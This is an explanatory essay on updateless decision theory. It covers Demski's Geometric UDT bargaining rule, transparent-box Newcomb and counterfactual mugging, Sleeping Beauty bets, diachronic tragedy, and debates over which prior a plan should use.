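A commenter on *Geometric UDT* thought that always making rainbows was the right answer, since people don't care which universe they are in on either hypothesis, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski replied that this would be true if people's preferences were an even mixture of the two. If the 50% instead expresses ignorance of their true values, a universe of rainbows might be an avoidable catastrophe, whereas his rule does at least as well as an updating AI whichever values are the true ones. It can still do worse than other policies. If people do value rainbows, always making rainbows is worth 200 to them, and his rule gives them 100. When pressed on this, Demski accepted that the expected-utility argument for tying the AI's values to the evidence assumes that people's values aren't nosy, and he suggested that some other way of handling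 uncertainty about values might support his rule.

### A bargain between two selves

The same rule can divide gains between the later selves of one agent. Suppose a fair coin decides whether self A or self B exists, and a perfect predictor passes money between them. Each self can give up at most 100 dollars. If A gives up *x* dollars, B receives 10*x*, and if B gives up *y* dollars, A receives *y*. With no deal, neither gives up anything, so A gains *y* − *x* from a deal and B gains 10*x* − *y*.

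| A gives up | B gives up | A's gain | B's gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | 0 |
| $100 | $0 | −$100 | $1,000 | $900 | Excluded |
| $100 | $100 | $0 | $900 | $900 | 0 |
| $55 | $100 | $45 | $450 | $495 | 20,250 |
| $10 | $100 | $90 | $0 | $90 | 0 |

The sum of the gains is 9*x*, because A receives whatever B gives up. It is highest at *x* = 100, where A gains nothing even if B gives up the full $100. An agent that follows ordinary UDT weights the two selves equally and so maximises this sum. It has A give up everything and is indifferent about what B does.

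To find the highest product, suppose first that B gives up its full $100. The product is then

(100 − *x*)(10*x* − 100) = 10(100 − *x*)(*x* − 10)

which is zero at *x* = 10 and at *x* = 100 and highest midway between them, at *x* = 55. A gains $45 and B gains $450. Having B give up less than $100 never leads to a higher product. Each self gets half of the most it could have obtained without leaving the other worse off, which is $90 for A and $900 for B.

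Before the toss, the bargain is worth 0.5 × 495 = $247.50 on average, while the ordinary updateless plan is worth $450. An earlier self that cares equally about A and B would therefore reject the bargain, but a self that knows it is A would much prefer it to the plan.

Demski notes that the result of such a bargain is always the best policy under *some* prior, though usually not under the agent's actual one. Here, that prior would give A a probability of 10/11 and B a probability of 1/11. A dollar from A then costs as much as the ten dollars it brings B, while a dollar from B is worth giving up. Every value of *x* is equally good at these weights, so they are compatible with the bargain, but only the product picks out $55.

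Maximizing the product also doesn't require deciding how much a dollar to A matters compared with a dollar to B. If every dollar were worth twice as much to B, all the products would double and the best policy would stay the same. The earlier self that arranges one-way transfers has to decide how to weigh A's dollars against B's.

### Opposed hypotheses

The rule in *Geometric UDT* has a weakness when two parties want exactly opposite things. Suppose that C and D join A and B, and that whatever C gains, D loses. No acceptable policy gives C or D a gain, so two factors in the product are always zero. The trade that earned A $45 and B $450 now scores zero, the same as no trade, so the rule is indifferent between them even though the trade harms nobody. One could ignore C and D in this case, but a pair that is only nearly opposed is harder to handle. If both could gain a cent from a policy that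 stops most of the trade between A and B, the rule might select that policy.

Demski expects the extreme case to be common in machine learning, where the set of hypotheses may be so broad that every set of values in it has an exact opposite. No policy can then benefit one hypothesis without harming another. He suggests requiring efficiency only within a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that very probably includes human values. This would make trade possible again, but someone has to choose the coalition, and the bargain guarantees nothing to hypotheses outside it.

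### When one self has nothing to offer

If B cannot give anything up, *y* is zero and A's gain is −*x*. Any transfer makes A worse off, however much B would receive, so A will accept only *x* = 0. In counterfactual mugging, the tails self is in A's position, so it keeps its money when it bargains with the heads self.

Whether an agent that follows Geometric UDT pays therefore depends on how one divides the prior into hypotheses. The agent refuses if "heads" and "tails" are separate hypotheses, but pays if "the coin is fair" is a single hypothesis, because it then averages over both outcomes. Demski's hypotheses are rival accounts of what people value or of which prior is correct, and each could contain both outcomes of a toss.

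In the transparent-box problem, the player's choice also depends on how the problem is divided into hypotheses. Suppose "the forecast is right" and "the forecast is wrong" are separate hypotheses. The fallback policy, "always take", pays $1,000 under the first and $11,000 under the second, while "always leave" pays $10,000 and $0. Compared with the fallback, "always leave" gains $9,000 if the forecast is right and loses $11,000 if it is wrong, so the rule excludes it and the player takes the small box. If the whole problem, with its 99% accuracy, is one hypothesis, the player leaves the small box, as under ordinary UDT.

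Demski offers a weighted version of the rule, which usually raises each hypothesis's gain to the power of its probability. Without the weights, splitting one hypothesis into two identical ones would give it two factors in the product, and so more influence on the result. But the weights only affect how a gain is divided among the hypotheses, so even a hypothesis with a probability of 1% can rule out any policy that does worse than the fallback under that hypothesis.

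A different fallback point can make a self accept a one-way transfer. In his 2024 essay, Demski supposed that the predictor would ask for $100 up to five times and that the player starts with $500. He took $0 as the fallback point for both selves. If the tails self pays *n* times, the product of what the two end up with is

(500 − 100*n*)(500 + 10,000*n*)

which is highest at *n* = 2. The tails self pays twice and then stops. But $0 is not what it would have without a deal, since it could keep its $500. With $500 as the fallback point for both, its gain is −100*n*, and it never pays.

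The mathematician Scott Garrabrant worked out a bargain across possible worlds in 2022. In his example, an agent's preferences are two parts saving the world and one part playing video games. The agent could be in any of five kinds of world, numbered 1 to 5, and its efforts to save the world are five times as effective in world 5 as in world 1. If one treats the wish to play as a single party that cares only about total playing time, the best bargain is to play all the time in worlds 1 and 2 and never in the other three.

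Garrabrant thinks this misdescribes the wish to play. The player in world 5 wants to play there and gets nothing from games in world 1. He therefore splits the wish into five parties, one for each world, and keeps the concern for saving the world as a single party that cares about all five. This resembles Christiano's account of his own selfish and altruistic preferences. In the new bargain, the agent spends a share of 1 − 1/*i* of its time on saving the world in world *i*:

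| World | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent saving the world | 0% | 50% | 67% | 75% | 80% |
| Time spent playing | 100% | 50% | 33% | 25% | 20% |

Every player gets some time, because the product would be zero if any got none. Garrabrant calls this roughly the most updateless version of the argument, with as much trade between worlds as possible. He allows that there might be a case for playing more, since the parts of the agent in other worlds aren't present to enforce their wishes.

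The players in worlds 4 and 5 still sacrifice playing time without compensation. If the agent bargained within a single world, it would play for a third of its time, but Garrabrant's players in those two worlds get less. They accept because he measures their gains from no playing time. If the fallback point were the third that each could get in its own world, as Demski's rule suggests, no player would agree to less. Then the concern for saving the world couldn't gain anything either, and the agent would spend two thirds of its time on it in every world.

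## Whether the empty-box self has reason to honour the plan

An empty-box self that cares only about itself can't gain by bargaining, because the full-box self has nothing to offer it. If it still ought to leave the $1,000, it must have some other reason. Defenders of the plan have proposed several reasons, and critics have answered each one.

### The wealth of players who leave

Players who always leave the small box do much better on average than players who always take it, and Yudkowsky and Soares count such results in favour of leaving. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz replies that it depends on how one measures success. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the comparison comes out as follows:

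| Players compared | Always take | Always leave |
|---|---|---|
| Those who see a full box | $11,000 | $10,000 |
| Those who see an empty box | $1,000 | $0 |
| All players, on average | $1,100 | $9,900 |

Among players who see the same box contents, takers always end up $1,000 ahead of leavers. The order reverses in the last row because 99% of leavers see a full box and 99% of takers see an empty one. Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox. A hospital can have better survival rates than its rival for both mild and severe cases, yet a worse rate overall because a larger share of its patients are severe cases. A patient who knows how ill she is should still choose that hospital. The comparison is imperfect because a player's policy affects whether the box is empty, whereas admitting patients to a hospital doesn't make them ill.

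Schwarz grants that it makes sense to consider a player's chances of ending up in each position, at least if those chances depend on the player's own dispositions. An engineer who wanted to build a successful agent would consider them. But the empty-box self is choosing a single act, not designing an agent, and the box stays empty whatever it does. Even the engineer might prefer an agent that takes both boxes, if the agent will meet predictors like the one in Schwarz's Newcomb's Revenge.

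Schwarz illustrates the conflict with a blackmail case. A blackmailer knows a secret that would ruin the victim if it became public, and offers to keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay and seldom blackmails anyone else. An FDT agent refuses, because agents that refuse seldom face blackmail. Schwarz calls this insane, since the victim can no longer choose not to be blackmailed. He admits that this isn't much of an objection, because Yudkowsky and Soares think paying is irrational and neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

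Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000. If the blackmailer is right 99% of the time, a policy of refusing costs 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,000 on average and a policy of paying costs $0.99, so an updateless agent would pay. It would refuse only if the blackmailer erred less than about once in a million times, so the plan requires this huge sacrifice only of a self that almost never exists. In the transparent-box problem, the amount the plan can require the empty-box self to give up also depends on the predictor's accuracy. At 99% accuracy, "always leave" remains the best policy until the small box holds $9,800, and a better predictor raises that limit.

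Schwarz also thinks agents can get many of the benefits of cooperation without a new decision theory. In his Prisoner's Dilemma between a woman and her clone, each serves one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. If the woman cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own, staying silent is never worse than confessing and sometimes better, even under CDT. Someone too proud to give in to blackmail likewise has an ordinary reason to refuse. Schwarz suggests that evolution may have favoured such concerns over a different decision rule.

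Schwarz's view is close to Christiano's, since both explain cooperation by what agents care about. But Schwarz means concern for people whom one's act can affect. He says that a CDT agent with this concern would still take both boxes, and that this doesn't matter much because such games practically never occur.

### What an agent that could rewrite itself would choose

Defenders of UDT object to EDT because an agent following EDT would rewrite itself before playing the transparent-box game, while an agent following UDT would not.

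Christiano accepts that the earlier self would want to rewrite itself, but denies that this gives the later self a reason to honour the plan. If the earlier self never managed the rewrite, the empty-box self isn't bound by that wish, just as the midnight creature isn't bound on Tuesday to make Monday's art.

DiGiovanni makes a related distinction between binding a later self and merely intending that it do something. If the earlier self can bind the later one, it should, and it doesn't need UDT to justify doing so. If it only forms an intention, the later self is free to ignore it, just as people are free to ignore a social norm that someone else has endorsed.

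DiGiovanni answers a possible objection that, on this view, nobody could carry out a plan, because there is always some delay between intending and acting. He replies that usually nothing relevant changes during the delay, or the intention itself settles what happens and leaves nothing more to decide. In the transparent-box problem, by contrast, the later self has learned something important and still has a decision to make. He also discusses cases in which people get their later selves to do unwelcome things. Someone who has worked up the willpower to go to the gym may find it easier to exercise than to go home, and someone who has promised to keep a secret may feel guilty about telling it. He finds it hard to imagine preparing himself so well that, with the open boxes in front of him, he would feel worse about taking both than about taking one.

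Joe Carlsmith put the case for simply following the plan in terms of Parfit's hitchhiker. In the desert, the traveller would be willing to set up a bomb that blows off their arm if they don't pay the driver, so why not skip the bomb and just pay? DiGiovanni replies with a case in which the traveller's mother, who values the traveller's life as much as the traveller does, meets them both in the city, and the frail and harmless driver demands that she burn $5. She has no reason to do it, because her child is already safe and burning the money achieves nothing. A defender of UDT can answer that the driver based the rescue on a forecast of what the traveller would do, not the mother. DiGiovanni thinks this makes no difference once everyone is in the city.

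He does think it could be useful to convince oneself of UDT in advance, but he worries that people will overestimate what their intentions can achieve. If a player hasn't really committed itself and the predictor expects it to take the $1,000, it may find the box empty and still leave the $1,000 out of loyalty to the plan. It would then lose that money without having gained the full box that a real commitment would have brought.

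It isn't even clear that every agent would want to become updateless. In 2023 Wei Dai published a list of open puzzles about UDT, including one about a large group in which most members follow UDT or TDT and a few follow CDT. Members play a single Prisoner's Dilemma in random pairs, and nobody can tell which theory anyone else follows. Suppose 90% are updateless and the prison sentences are the same as in Schwarz's example. The updateless members cooperate, because they would each serve five years if they all defected. They serve an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 years. The CDT members defect and serve an average of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 years. A CDT member who secretly became updateless would therefore expect to serve longer.

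One reader didn't think this was a serious problem for UDT, because you always benefit when others think you will act as they do and you know you won't. A cheat who is sure of not getting caught has the same advantage. This explains the result, but it also means that the rewriting argument works only if others can detect the change or have foreseen it. The predictor in the transparent-box problem can do this, so the argument works there for the earlier self.

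Dai's list also includes a puzzle about indexical preferences. They aren't reflectively consistent, and UDT avoids this only by assuming that the agent has none. Since people do seem to have them, Dai asks what people should do about it. A reply to Dai compares the conflict to hyperbolic discounting. On this view, it is always sensible to commit in advance to caring about one's copies, so not doing so is a failure of rationality that a rational agent should be able to repair through negotiation among its selves. But negotiation may work only when each self has something to offer, and the full-box self has nothing to offer.

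### Whether the average begs the question

A player who follows UDT might say that it is choosing a policy for the whole game, not just whether to take the small box, and that "always leave" makes the most money. DiGiovanni answers that this policy makes the most money only according to a prior that gives some probability to both a full and an empty box. The empty-box self already knows the box is empty, so DiGiovanni thinks the argument assumes its conclusion.

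The policy's value of $9,900 comes entirely from the case where the box is full, and the empty-box self knows the box is empty. It would need a reason to keep giving the full-box case a probability of 0.99. The principle that a rational agent evaluates policies by its prior can't be that reason, because the principle is itself in dispute.

Defenders of UDT like to say that rationality is about "winning", and DiGiovanni asks from whose perspective the player wins. The earlier self wins if the predictor expects its later self to leave the $1,000, but the later self, looking at an empty box, wins by taking the money.

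But an updating agent also has a basic assumption, that only worlds consistent with what it has seen should count. In *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, DiGiovanni says he can't call someone wrong for accepting as a bedrock principle that decisions should be best by the prior, but he doesn't see why anyone should go on deciding from a perspective they no longer hold. Ordinary experience can't settle this, because the two principles recommend the same acts in most everyday decisions.

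On Christiano's account, the charge of circularity succeeds against only some players. An empty-box self that still cares enough about the full-box self has a reason to count the $10,000, while one that has stopped caring can dismiss the average. The disagreement is then about what the player values, and appealing to the average can't establish that the player ought to value anything else.

One can also accept UDT's point that a predictor's forecast depends on how one reasons, but not use the prior or be committed to plans made before looking. A reader of DiGiovanni's essay describes an agent that uses functional decision theory but cares only about its present time and branch. It leaves the $1,000 in Newcomb's original problem, but takes it when it can see what is in the other box, and it refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging.

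### Sleeping Beauty's losing bets

The arguments so far compare averages, but updating can also lead to a loss that is certain. DiGiovanni reports an example that he adapts from the philosopher R. A. Briggs (2010). Someone offers Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once after heads and twice after tails, one bet on Sunday and another each time she wakes. Here *e* is a small amount of money:

| | Heads | Tails |
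|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | wins 15 + 2*e* | loses 15 − *e* |
| Bet at each waking | loses 20 − *e* | wins 5 + *e* |
| Total if she accepts every bet | loses 5 − 3*e* | loses 5 − 3*e* |

After heads, she wins 15 + 2*e* and loses 20 − *e*. After tails, she loses 15 − *e* and then wins 5 + *e* twice. If *e* is $1, she is $2 down either way.

On Sunday, she gives heads and tails equal probability, so the first bet is worth

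0.5 × (15 + 2*e*) − 0.5 × (15 − *e*) = 1.5*e*

and she accepts it. Suppose she follows EDT and, as a thirder, gives tails a probability of 2/3 when she wakes. Accepting the second bet is evidence that she accepts it at every waking, so if the coin landed tails she counts both wins, a total of 10 + 2*e*. The bet is then worth

2/3 × (10 + 2*e*) − 1/3 × (20 − *e*) = 5*e*/3

and she accepts again. This is the same double count as in Christiano's calculator example. An EDT agent that kept to a probability of one half would value the second bet at −5 + 1.5*e* and refuse it. So would a thirder who follows CDT, because she counts only the win at the present waking, and for her the bet is worth −10/3 + *e*.

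DiGiovanni replies that Beauty never makes a mistake. If she can commit on Sunday, she will take only the Sunday bet, which avoids a sure loss. If she can't, she must decide on waking, using the beliefs she has then. By then she expects to lose 5 − 4*e*/3 on the Sunday bet she has already taken, because she thinks tails is more likely. Accepting the second bet reduces her expected loss to 5 − 3*e*. She can see that the two bets together lose money, but she can no longer refuse the first.

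Critics object that if Beauty would bind herself not to act on her credence of 2/3, she can't believe it. DiGiovanni answers that an EDT agent ranks only the acts available to it, and a commitment removes some of them. She still acts on her belief whenever she has a choice. He adds that an EDT agent can face a sure loss even if it doesn't update as a thirder does. In a case that the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer published in 2017, this can happen because the copies plausibly act alike although their evidence differs slightly.

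The example also requires Beauty to care about what she wins at her other waking. If she cares only about her winnings at the present one, the second bet is worth −10/3 + *e* to her even under EDT, and she refuses it. The argument is therefore strongest against an agent that updates but still cares about its other copies, unlike Christiano's selfish player, who has stopped caring about them.

The selfish player also does not face a sure loss in the transparent-box game if the predictor can err, because "always take" pays more than "always leave" whenever the forecast is wrong. If the predictor is perfect, taking guarantees less money than leaving, but a player who always leaves never sees an empty box.

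### Diachronic tragedy

*Options and Diachronic Tragedy* (Hedden, 2013) examines a larger family of cases to which Beauty's bets belong. A sequence of acts is tragic if your preferences lead you to perform each act in it, even though you prefer some other possible sequence the whole time. In a case from Parfit, a young Russian nobleman holds left-wing views and knows that he will hold right-wing views by middle age. He can sign away $50,000 of a future inheritance to left-wing causes now, and at 60 he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing causes. Each self prefers to make its own gift, but the two gifts cancel out, so both selves would rather make neither.

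Philosophers often infer from such a loss that the preferences behind it are irrational. A person who prefers apple pie to blueberry, blueberry to cherry and cherry to apple will pay 10 cents for each of three swaps and end up with what they started with, which seems to show that the preferences are at fault. But few people would say that the nobleman is irrational just because his politics will change, and Hedden thinks philosophers have been inconsistent about when to draw the inference.

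One could support the inference by arguing that an agent with tragic preferences can't avoid doing something it ought not to do, because it either refuses an act it ought to perform or performs a sequence of acts it ought to avoid. Hedden denies that anyone ought or ought not to perform a sequence. On his view, a person rationally ought to do something only if they can do it and believe they can, and what they ought to do must depend on their present beliefs and desires. He concludes that only the decisions they can make now meet these conditions. The young nobleman can decide now to sign the contract, but unless he can bind himself, he can't now make the decision he will face at 60.

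Hedden compares a person's earlier and later selves to the players in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players do badly when both defect, yet most philosophers don't call either player irrational or the pair an irrational agent. He treats the selves in the same way. He can still criticise particular decisions, such as when a nobleman could have bound himself but neglected to. He can also call the pie-lover's preferences irrational on other grounds, because there can't be more reason to want apple than blueberry, blueberry than cherry, and cherry than apple.

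A common argument for taking both boxes relies on the principle that one shouldn't knowingly choose an act that leaves one worse off than some identifiable alternative would. According to *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, the philosopher Arif Ahmed thinks that whatever supports this principle for single acts also supports it for sequences of acts. On Hedden's view, sequences are relevantly different because an agent at the moment of choice can choose only a single act, not a whole sequence.

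Sure losses are awkward to use against updating in any case, because they have also been used to defend it. Hedden cites an argument by the philosopher David Lewis that if you change your beliefs in some other way when you get new evidence, a bookmaker can offer you bets that you will accept one by one and that together guarantee a loss. Both arguments can be valid, since Lewis's deals with ordinary evidence and Beauty's involves several wakings whose choices are linked. If Hedden is right, though, neither argument is enough to show that a way of forming beliefs is irrational.

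The empty-box self has a stronger case against honouring the plan than Beauty or the nobleman does. Those two can look back and wish that both of their selves had acted otherwise. But if the empty-box self cares only about itself, it prefers to take the $1,000, since leaving the money would not have given it anything better.

### Which prior the plan should use

An empty-box self that decides to honour the plan still has to know which beliefs the plan should start from. In the transparent-box problem, the easy answer seems to be the beliefs it had just before looking. Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on this question, argued in 2024 that there is no such easy answer in general, because an agent that keeps to a plan gives up some of the benefits of learning.

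He illustrates this with a version of counterfactual mugging in which the trillionth digit of pi replaces the coin. The predictor asks for $100 if the digit is even, and pays $1,000 if it is odd, provided that it expects the player to pay when the digit is even. A player who doesn't know the digit and thinks both cases equally likely values a policy of paying at 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $450. A player who works out that the digit is even and acts on this knowledge will refuse. A player who expects to meet this game therefore has a reason not to work out the digit.

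But the digit, like any other piece of mathematics, might be useful elsewhere. An agent that refused to learn anything a predictor might exploit would be badly equipped for almost everything else. Soto describes a range of theories between full updating and none, which differ in what kinds of information the agent updates on. He thinks decision theory doesn't settle the choice among them.

Soto argues that an agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything and then deciding which information to use, because the same problem arises for how it decides. If its way of deciding depends on everything it has learned, it has already updated; otherwise, it is following a fixed plan.

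A plan made from poor beliefs can turn out very badly. Soto uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose a driver gets 10 for going straight while the other swerves, −10 for swerving while the other goes straight, 0 if both swerve and −50 if they crash. Committing to go straight is the better plan if the chance that the other will swerve is above 80%. If two drivers each put that chance at 90% and commit to going straight before learning anything about the other, they will crash. They would have avoided the crash if either had been willing to learn what the other was doing and respond to it. Soto was asking whether superintelligent AI systems would all settle on the same degree of updatelessness, and he thought it less than 50% likely that most of them would.

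In the transparent-box problem, it is clear which facts depend on the prediction. Suppose the player is unsure at first whether the predictor is right 99% of the time or only half the time, and can look up the predictor's record. The best policy by the original prior is to leave the small box if the record is excellent and take it if the record is no better than chance. The player can learn from the record in the ordinary way, because the player's policy doesn't affect it. Only what the player sees in the big box needs special treatment. Outside such a well-described game, an agent may not know which facts depend on a forecast of its behaviour.

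Soto discusses a compromise in which the prior changes slowly. A small planner learns gradually and sets policies, while a larger agent learns quickly and carries them out. The planner might recommend payment in counterfactual mugging for a long time, but it could eventually stop. Suppose the planner's beliefs run a day behind those of a player in the transparent-box game. The player leaves the $1,000 if it has to choose at once, but if it can wait until tomorrow, the planner will know by then that the box is empty and will recommend taking the money. A predictor that foresees the wait will leave the box empty. Another approach, Geometric UDT, bargains among hypotheses instead of choosing one date for the prior.

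Perhaps no prior is uniquely correct. In the discussion of Dai's list, a contributor argued that agents with different priors do well in different universes, so we should expect the choice of prior to be partly subjective. Dai had said he would find such an answer unsatisfying. In 2023 he was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track. He thought its advocates might have interested more philosophers by presenting it as evidence that decision theory is more puzzling than anyone had realised, rather than as a clear advance.

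Another of his puzzles is that UDT assumes an agent can read its own program and work out what else depends on it, which people can't do. A person who finds the big box empty doesn't know for certain that they were disposed to honour the plan, and the empty box is evidence that they weren't.
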